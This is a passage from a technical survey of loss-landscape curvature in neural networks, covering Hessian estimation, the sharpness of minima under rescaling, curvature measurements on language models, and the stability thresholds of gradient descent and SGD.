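The Lanczos algorithm makes better use of the same Hessian-vector products. At each step it subtracts from $Hv$ the parts that lie along the two most recent vectors and records the coefficients in a small matrix. After $m$ steps this matrix is $m\times m$, and its largest and smallest eigenvalues approximate those of $H$, so the method finds negative curvature as well as the sharpness. In exact arithmetic all the vectors would be perpendicular, but rounding errors make them lose this property and create false copies of eigenvalues, known as ghosts. Making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones removes the ghosts but requires storing every vector, each with as many entries as the network has parameters.

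Hutchinson's method estimates the trace by drawing a vector $v$ with independent random entries of $+1$ or $-1$ and computing $v^\top Hv=\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}v_iv_j$. The terms with $i\neq j$ average to zero over many draws, while those with $i=j$ always equal $H_{ii}$, so the average approaches the trace. Running Lanczos from several random vectors estimates the spectral density, which is the whole distribution of eigenvalues. With $s$ vectors and $m$ steps each, this takes about as much computation as $2sm$ gradients.

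Treating each layer separately would take less computation, but it leaves out the curvature that comes from moving several layers together. In the model $f=ab$ at $(1,1)$ with label 1, each parameter alone has curvature 1, but the sharpness is 2. When Granziol and Juarev dropped the cross-layer entries for Qwen-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, the error in $Hv$ averaged 94% of the length of $Hv$.

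### What sharpness and trace each leave out

A Hessian with one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 zeros has the same trace, 100, as a Hessian with 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.1. But its top eigenvalue is a thousand times as large, so gradient descent would need a step size a thousand times smaller to settle at that minimum. If every parameter receives independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the loss at a minimum rises on average by about $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the trace, which is the same in both cases. Conversely, a Hessian with one eigenvalue of 10 and the rest zero has the same top eigenvalue as a Hessian with 1,000 eigenvalues of 10, but noise raises the loss a thousand times as much at the second minimum.

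When a network exactly fits $n$ single-output examples, the Hessian has at most $n$ nonzero eigenvalues, and its trace lies between the sharpness and $n$ times the sharpness. Away from a minimum, the trace can be misleading because positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel. For example, eigenvalues of $5$ and $-5$ give a trace of zero, the same as on a flat surface.

### Scale, batches and coordinates

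Some differences between sharpness measurements come from convention. Summing the loss over examples instead of averaging it multiplies the sharpness by $n$, and leaving out the factor of $\tfrac12$ in squared loss doubles it. Label units also matter. For $f=ab$, the flattest exact fit to a label $w>0$ has sharpness $2w$, so recording a length as 100 centimetres instead of 1 metre raises this sharpness from 2 to 200. Squared loss and cross-entropy measure error on different scales, so the ratio of their sharpness values has no direct meaning.

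Measured sharpness also depends on the number of examples used. The largest eigenvalue of an average of matrices is never more than the average of their largest eigenvalues, so sharpness measured on small random batches is, on average, at least as high as on the full data. In the earlier case of two perpendicular output gradients of length 1, the sharpness is $\tfrac12$ on both examples together but 1 on either alone. The trace does not have this bias and is 1 in all three cases.

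At a non-interpolating minimum, the loss on a batch can also have negative curvature that the full loss lacks. For example, this happens in the model $f=ab$ with labels 0 and 2 when the batch contains only the label-0 example. It cannot happen at an interpolating minimum.

Curvature also depends on the choice of parameters, especially away from a minimum. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) gives the rule for replacing $\theta$ with new parameters $\phi$ through $\theta=g(\phi)$. The new Hessian is $(\nabla g)^\top H\,\nabla g$ plus a term that multiplies the gradient of the loss by the second derivatives of $g$. For example, the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ has curvature 1 at $\theta=1$. Substituting $\theta=\sqrt\phi$ turns the loss into $\tfrac12\phi$, which has curvature 0, and substituting $\theta=\phi^{1/4}$ gives a curvature of $-\tfrac18$ at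 the same point. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the extra term disappears. A smooth, invertible change of parameters can then change the sizes of the eigenvalues but not how many are positive, negative or zero.

The same rule separates interpolating minima from other regular minima. In the earlier one-parameter example with labels $1$ and $-1$, the minimum at $\theta=0$ is regular because both examples have curvature 1. Now let $\theta=\phi+\phi^2$, which describes the same set of models near zero. The examples' gradients are $-1$ and $+1$, so their curvatures become $1-2=-1$ and $1+2=3$. The average is still 1, but the minimum is no longer regular. An interpolating minimum stays interpolating under any such change because every example's gradient is zero, so no extra term appears.

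### Rescaling a ReLU network

Dinh and colleagues' best-known argument uses only a rescaling of the weights. ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every $\alpha>0$, so multiplying one layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged, as in a deep linear network.

Take a network with one hidden neuron, $f(x)=b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$, and one training example with input 1 and label 1. The parameters $(a,b)=(1,1)$ fit it exactly. With $\alpha=10$ they become $(10,\,0.1)$, and since $0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the two networks agree on every possible input. Their Hessians are

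$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.01&1\\1&100\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sharpness is 2 for the first and 100.01 for the second. The trace equals the sharpness in both cases because the other eigenvalue is zero. In general, the first layer's block of the Hessian is divided by $\alpha^2$, the second layer's block is multiplied by $\alpha^2$, and the entries that link the two layers stay the same.

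Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum that is as sharp as one likes. In deeper networks, rescaling can push at least $r-k$ eigenvalues above any chosen bound at once, where $r$ is the rank of the Hessian and $k$ is the number of weights in the smallest layer. For a network that fits 50,000 examples with linearly independent output gradients and has 512 weights in its smallest layer, that is at least 49,488 eigenvalues.

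Measuring the loss at a finite distance has the same problem. Within a radius of 0.1 of $(1,1)$, the loss is at most about 0.011. Within the same radius of the equivalent parameters $(0.1,\,10)$, it reaches at least 0.5, because the output is zero at $(0,10)$. Another definition of flatness uses the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays low. Dinh and colleagues show that this volume is infinite for every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers, so it cannot rank these minima.

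The argument shows that a sharp network can predict as well as a flat one, since the two can be the same function, but not that training produces such badly scaled networks. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes an experiment that rescaled a network by $\alpha=5$ partway through training. This left the function unchanged at first, but created large gradients that could push SGD towards a different function. Marion and Chizat's result on deep linear networks also suggests that training can avoid bad scaling, because training from small weights kept the layers balanced and the sharpness near its lower limit. Sharpness may therefore still be informative for networks trained in the same way, but differences in sharpness across architectures or initial scales can come from the scaling of the weights alone.

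### Measures that allow for scale

One remedy is to measure each weight's movement relative to its size. *ASAM* (2021) does this in a training method that seeks parameters whose neighbours also have low loss. Large weights may move further than small ones, so the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid instead of a ball, as *SAMSON* (2022) describes it. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, apply the same idea to the Hessian, multiplying each entry $H_{ij}$ by $|w_i|\,|w_j|$, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the two weights concerned. For the ReLU example, both Hessians become

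$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so the adaptive sharpness is 2 for both networks. Another remedy, in *Minimum sharpness* (2021), is to take the smallest trace over all rescalings of the network. In this example that is also 2.

Cheng and colleagues point out that a sharpness measure unaffected by rescaling can still differ between sets of weights that give the same function. A network with two hidden neurons can produce the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with input weights of 1 and output weights of either $(1,0)$ or $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. On the same training example, the adaptive sharpness is 2 with the first output weights and 1 with the second.

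Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have many more equivalent settings. Their attention layers compare words using the product of two weight matrices, so multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse leaves the product unchanged. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that existing measures fail on transformers because of these symmetries, and define sharpness on a space that treats equivalent settings as a single point. They define the neighbourhood of a point along curved paths in this space, and find that a first-order approximation to those paths gives back the adaptive measures.

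*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) goes further and proposes a measure that has the same value for all smoothly related parameters that give the same function. It measures distance with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the network's predictions change as the parameters move. This kind of invariance can remove the difference between flat and sharp minima. With squared loss, the Fisher matrix is proportional to the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, which is the whole Hessian at an exact fit. Dividing the curvature of the loss by the Fisher curvature would therefore give the same constant in every curved direction at every exact fit, whether flat or sharp.

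### A proxy that changes when the predictions do not

Researchers often replace an exact measure with a bound that is easier to compute. In September 2026, Opazo, in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed how this can bring back the dependence on parameters that the exact measure had removed. The measure is relative flatness, which combines the curvature of a classifier's last layer with the size of its weights. Let $h$ be the input to that layer, $W$ its weight matrix with one row per class, and $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities. The exact measure and the proxy are

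$$\kappa=\|h\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\big(W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W\big),\qquad B=\|W\|_F^2\,\|h\|^2\,(1-\|p\|^2),$$

where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The proxy is never smaller than the exact measure.

Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ shifts all the outputs equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities and $\kappa$ unchanged but can make $B$ arbitrarily large. With two classes, $h=1$ and weights $0$ and $\log 2$, the probabilities are $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$, $\kappa$ is about 0.107 and $B$ is about 0.214. Adding 10 to both weights raises $B$ to about 95.

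Subtracting the average row from every row removes this freedom and gives the smallest value of $B$ that any shift can produce. In five ordinary image classifiers, the uncentred proxy started only 10% to 12% above the centred one, and weight decay narrowed the gap. Centring mattered more when Opazo used the proxy as a training penalty. Each of 45 tests started from two copies of a network with the same predictions, one of them shifted so that its uncentred proxy was 100 times as large. After one training step with the uncentred penalty, the two copies' predictions differed in every test, whereas with the centred penalty they still matched almost to numerical precision. But centring does not make the proxy accurate. On networks trained to do modular addition, the centred proxy was still more than 100 times the exact measure.

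Opazo's other objection concerns non-interpolating minima. In 2026, Walter and colleagues had used the proxy to certify how far an input could change before the loss rose by a given amount. They left each example's gradient out of their formula, reasoning that the network was at a minimum of the training loss, but this is valid only if the minimum interpolates. In Opazo's counterexample, the same input appears three times, twice with class 1 and once with class 0. The best model gives class 1 a probability of $\tfrac23$, and the three gradients are proportional to $-\tfrac13$, $-\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$, so they sum to zero. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the formula's limit.

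### Measurements on large language models

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, measure curvature without Hessian-vector products. They take the update the optimiser is about to make, search for the smallest step size $\eta_c$ at which it would raise the loss, and define the critical sharpness as $2/\eta_c$. The search doubles or halves the step size until it brackets $\eta_c$, then narrows the interval. It usually needs five or six loss evaluations and no gradients beyond the one already computed for training.

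If the loss is close to quadratic and the optimiser is gradient descent, the critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of the gradient along the eigenvectors. It therefore never exceeds the true sharpness and can be far below it. For example, with eigenvalues 10 and 1 and gradient components 1 and 3, the critical sharpness is $(1\cdot10+9\cdot1)/10=1.9$, while the true sharpness is 10. The two measures can also change differently during training. In small image classifiers trained on full batches, Kalra and colleagues found that the true sharpness rose gradually, while the critical sharpness stayed nearly constant at first and then jumped.

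For Adam, the relevant matrix is the Hessian rescaled by the optimiser's step sizes. In smaller language models, critical sharpness followed this matrix's top eigenvalue. Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in saved versions of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It fell quickly at the start of training, then rose through the rest of the 4-trillion-token main run and a later 50-billion-token stage. These results are evidence about curvature along the optimiser's path, but they do not measure the top eigenvalue directly.

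The result also depends on the text used for the update and the text used to measure the loss. When the update came mostly from mathematical data, the critical sharpness of the loss was about ten times as high on general web text as on the other tasks measured. Adding web text to the training mixture lowered the sharpness on web text.

Other measures tie curvature even more closely to the optimiser. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one for Muon, which adjusts whole weight matrices at a time. The measure is the largest curvature divided by the size of the gradient, both in norms suited to Muon's updates, and the paper applies it to models of up to 1 billion parameters. This ratio can describe training in progress, but it has no finite value at a minimum with positive curvature, because the gradient there is zero.

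In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) instead add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $10^{-5}$ to every parameter and use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities change. They checked this proxy against the true top eigenvalue on saved versions of Pythia-14m, and the two followed each other closely through training.

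That agreement is only an empirical finding about one small model, because for small noise the proxy is approximately $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the trace of the Gauss-Newton part, not an estimate of the top eigenvalue. It therefore leaves out the residual part and cannot detect negative curvature. The proxy rose during the training of five larger models. In two of them, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, it stayed flat while the step size was constant and climbed when the step size fell. Rofin and colleagues did not reproduce this pattern when they trained the 3-billion-parameter model for another 2,000 steps, with and without a falling step size. The proxy drifted slightly down in both runs, which they suspect was due to the change of training data or the short run.

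The largest model in this group is OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. Granziol and Juarev estimated its spectral density on 64-token excerpts from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and found large negative eigenvalues. If these are real, the loss on those excerpts curves downwards in some directions, so the model is not at a minimum. Even if the gradient were zero, the point would be a saddle.

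The estimate is rough. It used only ten Lanczos steps and did not re-orthogonalise the vectors, because storing them all would have taken too much memory. A small sample of text can also produce negative eigenvalues that a larger one would average away. On Pythia-160M, using 30 times as much data barely changed the spectrum, but Granziol and Juarev could not run the same check on the large model, and they call the plot "only indicative".

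They also infer that the model has not memorised the text. Negative curvature gives some support for this, because it can come only from the part of the Hessian outside the Gauss-Newton term. For cross-entropy, that part shrinks to zero as the model's probabilities for the correct words approach 1. Large negative eigenvalues therefore suggest that the model is far from certain about at least some of the words.

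But a model that had memorised the articles, and could recite each one from its opening, could still be uncertain about the words in these excerpts, because the first few words of a 64-token excerpt rarely identify the article. The eigenvalues also do not show whether the model reached a minimum of its own training loss, since OpenAI has not published the training data and WikiText-2 may not resemble it. A model that fits its training data exactly can still have negative curvature on other data. For example, the model $f=ab$ at $(1,1)$ exactly fits a training label of 1, but its loss Hessian has a negative eigenvalue on a new example with the same input and label 0.

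## Which minima gradient descent can settle in

If gradient descent starts at a minimum, it stays there because the gradient is zero. If it starts nearby, it may return or move away, depending on the curvature and the step size. With full batches, only the average Hessian matters, so the same stability limit applies to interpolating and non-interpolating minima. With random batches, the limit also depends on how much the curvature differs between examples.

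### The full-batch limit

Let $\delta_t=\theta_t-\theta^*$ be the displacement from a minimum. Close to the minimum the gradient is approximately $H\delta_t$, so the update becomes

$$\delta_{t+1}=(I-\eta H)\,\delta_t .$$

This linearised update multiplies the displacement along each eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is between 0 and $1/\eta$, the displacement shrinks steadily. Between $1/\eta$ and $2/\eta$, each step overshoots and lands on the other side of the minimum, but closer to it. Above $2/\eta$, each step lands on the other side and farther away, so the displacement grows exponentially. Gradient descent can therefore settle at a minimum only if the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$.

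*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic loss whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. Gradient descent is stable on this loss when the step size $\eta$ is below $2/20=0.1$. At $\eta=0.09$ it converges in both directions, while at $\eta=0.11$ it diverges in the direction with eigenvalue 20 and converges in the other. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next, changes the limit. With a momentum parameter $\beta$ of 0.9, the highest stable sharpness is $3.8/\eta$ for the standard (Polyak) form and about $1.36/\eta$ for Nesterov's variant.

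For the model $f=ab$ with label 1, a step size of 0.5 limits the sharpness of a stable minimum to 4. The exact fit at $(2,\,0.5)$ has sharpness 4.25, so it is unstable: each step multiplies a small displacement across the curve by $1-0.5\cdot4.25=-1.125$. At $(1,1)$ the sharpness is 2 and the factor is zero, so a single step removes almost all of a small displacement across the curve. Both fits compute the same function, but gradient descent with this step size can converge only to the one at $(1,1)$.

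### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues found that training usually does not end at minima far below the limit, so the limit matters in practice. They used full-batch gradient descent to train a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness kept rising while it was below $2/\eta$. They call this progressive sharpening and do not know why it happens.

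At $\eta=0.01$ the sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The parameters then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, and after about 215 more steps the oscillation was large enough to make the loss spike. The loss then resumed its fall, with frequent short rises, whereas a quadratic loss would have diverged. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from $2/200$ to $2/300$ during another run, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped only at the new limit of 300.

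A small enough step size keeps the sharpness below the limit but can be impractical. When a larger image classifier was trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so staying below the limit throughout training would require a step size under 0.0009.

Networks at the edge of stability are still training, so these measurements do not yet describe minima. *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, by Wu, Ma and E, reports earlier experiments that do describe minima. They trained networks on 1,000 images with squared loss until the training loss was below $10^{-4}$, then measured the sharpness. The images came from FashionMNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, or from two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each value is the mean of five runs.

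| Step size $\eta$ | Limit $2/\eta$ | Sharpness, FashionMNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

Nearly every run ended with its sharpness close to the stability limit, although stability only requires that the sharpness not exceed it. The exception was FashionMNIST at the smallest step size, where training finished before the sharpness had risen to 200. Larger steps found much flatter fits to the same data, but gradient descent with small steps did not reach them. Apart from that exception, the sharpness of a nearly exact fit mainly reflects the step size.

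### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Gradient descent avoids diverging at the edge of stability through a mechanism known as self-stabilisation. The oscillation keeps the parameters off the surface of exact fits, so a weak gradient along that surface can move them towards flatter fits. At a distance $y$ from the surface along the top eigenvector, this gradient is about $\tfrac12y^2\nabla\lambda(p)$, where $p$ is the nearest exact fit and $\lambda(p)$ is its sharpness. Because $y$ is squared, the gradient points the same way on both sides of the valley, so its effects add up over the oscillation. The drift speeds up as the oscillation grows. Once the sharpness falls below $2/\eta$, the oscillation shrinks and the drift fades.

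In the model $f=ab$ the effect can be computed exactly. Let $r=ab-1$ be the residual. One step of gradient descent multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2r^2$, and the sharpness of an exact fit is $\sqrt{(a^2-b^2)^2+4}$. If $\eta|r|$ is small, every step with a nonzero residual therefore moves the parameters towards a flatter fit, though only very slightly when $\eta|r|$ is tiny. Starting from $(2,\,0.6)$ with $\eta=0.5$, the product $ab$ alternates between values above and below 1. The residual grows in size from 0.2 to about 0.25 over five steps and then shrinks, and the parameters settle near $(1.85,\,0.54)$, where the sharpness is about 3.7. With $\eta=0.01$, the parameters move from the same starting point to an exact fit without oscillating, and the sharpness there is about 4.15.

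*Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) proves that this description holds near the flattest exact fits for a broad class of least-squares problems with any number of examples. In suitable coordinates, the movement has three parts. The position along the surface follows gradient descent on the sharpness, with an effective step size proportional to $y^2$. Each step multiplies the displacement along the top eigenvector by about $1-\eta\lambda$, with a cubic correction that stops it from growing indefinitely. Displacements along the other curved directions shrink to zero.

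What happens next depends on how $\eta$ compares with $2/\lambda_*$, where $\lambda_*$ is the sharpness of the flattest fits. For $f=ab$ with label 1, which belongs to this class, $\lambda_*=2$ and the critical step size is 1. With a smaller step size, as in the run above, gradient descent converges exponentially fast once it reaches a stable part of the surface, and generally stops before reaching a flattest fit. At exactly $\eta=1$ it reaches a flattest fit, but slowly, and its distance from that fit after $t$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$.

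When the step size is slightly above the critical value, no exact fit is stable, and the parameters end up alternating between two points. For $f=ab$ with $\eta=1.05$, these are approximately $(1.09,\,1.09)$ and $(0.87,\,0.87)$, where the outputs are 1.19 and 0.76. The loss stays small but positive, even though the model can fit the label exactly.

These theorems apply only to runs that start close to the flattest fits. MacDonald and Vidal say that the theorems do not explain progressive sharpening, or the edge of stability before training is near such a fit. The theorems also assume that the largest eigenvalue is strictly larger than the second, so that there is a single direction of oscillation.

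Pushing the sharpness as low as possible can also make it harder to fit the data. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) chose a new step size at every iteration and accepted steps that temporarily raised the loss. The product of step size and sharpness was very often above 2 from the start of training. With $K$ classes and squared error averaged over the $K$ outputs, the loss always has curvature $2/K$ in each of the final layer's biases, so the sharpness is at least $2/K$. Some runs reached this lower bound early, and then the training loss barely fell for many steps. The gradient there was close to zero, and in some cases the smaller eigenvalues came in positive and negative pairs, so those points were saddles, not minima. When Galli and colleagues capped the step size below $K$, the parameters passed through slightly sharper regions and training succeeded.

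### Why random batches need a stricter limit

If the parameters move slightly away from an interpolating minimum, each batch's gradient pushes them back in proportion to that batch's curvature, which can be much larger than the average.

If a one-parameter model fits two examples exactly and their losses have curvatures 0 and 2, the average curvature is 1, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to a step size of 2. SGD with one example per batch multiplies the displacement from the minimum by either $1$ or $1-2\eta$, each with probability one half. At $\eta=1.5$ the factors are $1$ and $-2$, so the mean squared displacement grows by a factor of $(1+4)/2=2.5$ per step, while full-batch gradient descent halves the size of the displacement. The mean squared displacement stops growing only when $|1-2\eta|\le1$, so the threshold step size for SGD is 1. If both examples had curvature 1, the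 Hessian would be the same but the threshold for SGD would be 2.

Wu, Ma and E give the general formula for one parameter. If the curvatures have mean $a$ and standard deviation $s$, a step with one example multiplies the mean squared displacement by

$$(1-\eta a)^2+\eta^2s^2 .$$

The first term is the effect of full-batch gradient descent, and the second is the extra growth caused by differences between examples. Stability requires the sum to be at most 1, which gives a threshold of $2a/(a^2+s^2)$.

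For many parameters, they define the non-uniformity $s$ as the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $\frac1n\sum_iH_i^2-H^2$. Their stability condition then implies two simpler ones, which for batches of $B$ examples much smaller than the data set are

$$\text{sharpness}\le\frac2\eta,\qquad s\le\frac{\sqrt B}{\eta}\ \text{(approximately)}.$$

The sharpness limit is always necessary for stability, because the average displacement under SGD follows full-batch gradient descent. With more than one parameter, the non-uniformity limit comes from a condition that is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so violating this limit alone does not prove that a minimum is unstable.

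The limits still predicted behaviour well in an experiment that switched optimisers. Wu and colleagues first used full-batch gradient descent with $\eta=0.1$ to fit FashionMNIST images, including some with random labels. It reached a minimum with sharpness 19.9, just inside the limit of 20, and non-uniformity 51.7. They then ran SGD from that minimum at the same step size. SGD left the minimum with batches of one and four examples, for which the non-uniformity limits are about 10 and 20. It stayed with batches of 100, for which the limit is about 100.

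The limit on non-uniformity alone does not explain why small batches also lead to lower sharpness, since a sharp minimum can have identical curvature on every example. But sharpness and non-uniformity were roughly proportional in the trained networks, so keeping non-uniformity low also kept sharpness low, though this proportionality is an empirical observation that has not been proved.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, extend the analysis from squared displacements to higher powers. For each order $k$, they consider the average of all $k$-fold products of the displacement's components, which evolves by a fixed linear rule, and give a necessary and sufficient condition for it to stay bounded. The condition is hard to check, but it implies a simple bound for every parameter $\theta_j$:

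$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^{2k}\le\frac{2^kB^{k-1}}{\eta^k}.$$

For $k=1$, this limits the mean squared derivative to $2/\eta$. Higher orders restrict rare large derivatives more tightly. If the derivative is $c$ on one example in 10,000 and zero on the rest, the bound on $c^2$ at batch size 1 falls from $20{,}000/\eta$ for $k=1$ to $200/\eta$ for $k=2$. Ma and Ying use these bounds to relate stability to how smoothly the network's output varies with its input.

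### The exact mean-square threshold

Mulayoff and Michaeli turned the condition for squared displacements into an explicit formula. Let $M_t$ be the average of $\delta_t\delta_t^\top$ over all possible sequences of batches. At an interpolating minimum, averaging one linearised update gives

$$M_{t+1}=M_t-\eta(HM_t+M_tH)+\eta^2\Big[(1-p)HM_tH+\frac pn\sum_{i=1}^nH_iM_tH_i\Big],$$

$$p=\frac{n-B}{B(n-1)} .$$

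The number $p$ falls from 1 for single examples to 0 for the full batch, and is close to $1/B$ when the data set is large. To solve for the threshold, write the entries of $M$ as one long vector. The Kronecker product $H\otimes H$ is then the matrix that turns $M$ into $HMH$. Define

$$C=\tfrac12(H\otimes I+I\otimes H),\qquad D=(1-p)\,H\otimes H+\frac pn\sum_{i=1}^nH_i\otimes H_i .$$

The update multiplies the vector by $I-2\eta C+\eta^2D$, and the threshold is

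$$\eta^*=\frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}(C^\dagger D)},$$

where $C^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $C$, which acts as an inverse except in directions where $C$ is zero. The formula has the same form as the full-batch threshold, with $\lambda_{\max}(C^\dagger D)$, the generalised sharpness, in place of the sharpness.

The difficult step was to show that an ordinary eigenvalue gives the answer. Ma and Ying's condition required a search restricted to matrices with no negative eigenvalues, because a matrix of mean squared displacements cannot have any. Mulayoff and Michaeli proved that the fastest-growing matrix never has negative eigenvalues, so the restriction can be dropped.

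With one parameter the formula reduces to $2a/(a^2+ps^2)$. If half the examples in a large data set have curvature 0 and half have curvature 2, the threshold for batch size $B$ is about $2/(1+1/B)$. This gives 1 for a batch size of 1, 1.33 for 2, 1.6 for 4 and 1.94 for 32, compared with 2 for the full batch. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that the threshold never decreases as the batch size grows.

They also describe a simpler algorithm with the same threshold. At each step it uses a single random example with probability $p$ and the full data set otherwise. SGD with batches of 32 from a large data set therefore has the same stability threshold as full-batch gradient descent in which about one step in 32 uses a single example.

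How quickly the threshold approaches the full-batch value depends on how similar the examples' Hessians are. Suppose 1,000 examples have perpendicular output gradients of length 1. Each $H_i$ has a single eigenvalue of 1 in its own direction, and the average Hessian has 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.001. The full-batch threshold is 2,000, but for SGD with batch size $B$ the exact formula gives $2B$, which is 2 for single examples and 64 for batches of 32. If all the output gradients coincide, the threshold is 2 at every batch size. So a moderate batch size makes SGD as stable as full-batch gradient descent only if the examples curve the loss in similar directions.

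In *A Precise Characterization of SGD Stability Using Loss Surface Geometry*, Dexter, Ocejo and colleagues (2024) summarise this similarity in one number, the coherence $\sigma$, which is 1 when the examples' curved directions are perpendicular and larger when they overlap. They prove that SGD diverges if the sharpness exceeds $\frac{\sigma}{\eta}\big(\frac nB-1\big)^{-1/2}$. This condition is much easier to compute than the exact threshold but can be loose. In the perpendicular example with single-example batches, it guarantees divergence only above a step size of about 32, while the exact threshold is 2.

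### Minima that do not interpolate

Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that the same formula gives the threshold at regular minima, in the directions where the loss curves. The individual examples' gradients are not all zero at these minima, so SGD keeps moving even below the threshold, but its mean squared displacement in those directions stays finite. The nonzero gradients affect how widely SGD spreads around the minimum, but not the step size at which it becomes unstable. In the earlier model with output $\theta$ and labels $1$ and $-1$, both curvatures are 1, so the threshold is 2 for every batch size. The threshold is also 2 when both labels are 1 and the model fits them exactly.

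The theorem does not cover minima where some example has negative curvature, which earlier sections suggest are the usual kind of inexact minimum in nonlinear networks. The calculation still works with one parameter, and it shows how much differences in curvature between examples can matter. The earlier example of a non-regular minimum has curvatures $1$ and $-\tfrac12$. Their mean is $\tfrac14$, so the full-batch threshold is 8. The mean of their squares is $0.625$, so the threshold with one example per batch is $2\cdot0.25/0.625=0.8$, ten times smaller. Sharpness alone would make this minimum look unusually easy to settle in.

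### The MNIST test

To test the theory on a nonlinear network, Mulayoff and Michaeli trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons on 1,024 MNIST images of handwritten digits from four classes. They used squared loss, and each network had 807,940 parameters, enough to fit the data almost exactly. All runs started from the same point, with weights 15 times their usual size. Such large weights make nearby minima very sharp, so SGD has to move away from them until it finds a stable one. The step size started very small and rose gradually to its final value. A run counted as converged once its loss had stayed below $10^{-6}$ for 200 epochs.

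For batch sizes of 32 and above, the sharpness at the end of training was almost exactly $2/\eta$, as for full-batch gradient descent. For smaller batches it was lower, and much lower for the smallest. This matches the theory, in which a smaller batch size lowers the threshold and so excludes some minima that full-batch gradient descent could settle in.

A low sharpness alone does not show that these runs stopped at the exact threshold. For that, the generalised sharpness would have to equal $2/\eta$, but computing it involves a matrix with about $6.5\times10^{11}$ rows. Mulayoff and Michaeli instead calculated a lower bound:

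$$\lambda_{\max}(C^\dagger D)\ \ge\ \max_{\|v\|=1}\left\{v^\top Hv+p\,\frac{\frac1n\sum_i\big(v^\top H_iv-v^\top Hv\big)^2}{v^\top Hv}\right\}.$$

The first term is the average curvature along $v$, and the second grows with the variation between examples. The generalised sharpness of a stable minimum lies between this bound and the threshold $2/\eta$. For batch sizes 1 and 2, the bound and the threshold coincided over a wide range of step sizes, so these runs must have ended at the threshold. At somewhat larger batch sizes the bound and $2/\eta$ differed, so the exact generalised sharpness is uncertain.

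Mulayoff and Michaeli used large initial weights and gradually increased the step size so that runs would stop at the threshold. The results therefore support the formula for the threshold but do not show that ordinary training always ends there. They also left out runs that failed to converge within 40,000 epochs. The batch size of 32 is specific to this setting, and data whose output gradients were closer to perpendicular would need larger batches.

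### Limits on the trace and the Frobenius norm

Full-batch stability limits only the largest eigenvalue, so a Hessian with thousands of eigenvalues just below $2/\eta$ is acceptable. SGD can also restrict their total. Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that with squared loss and one example per batch, a stable exact fit must satisfy

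$$\mathrm{Tr}(H)\le\frac2\eta .$$

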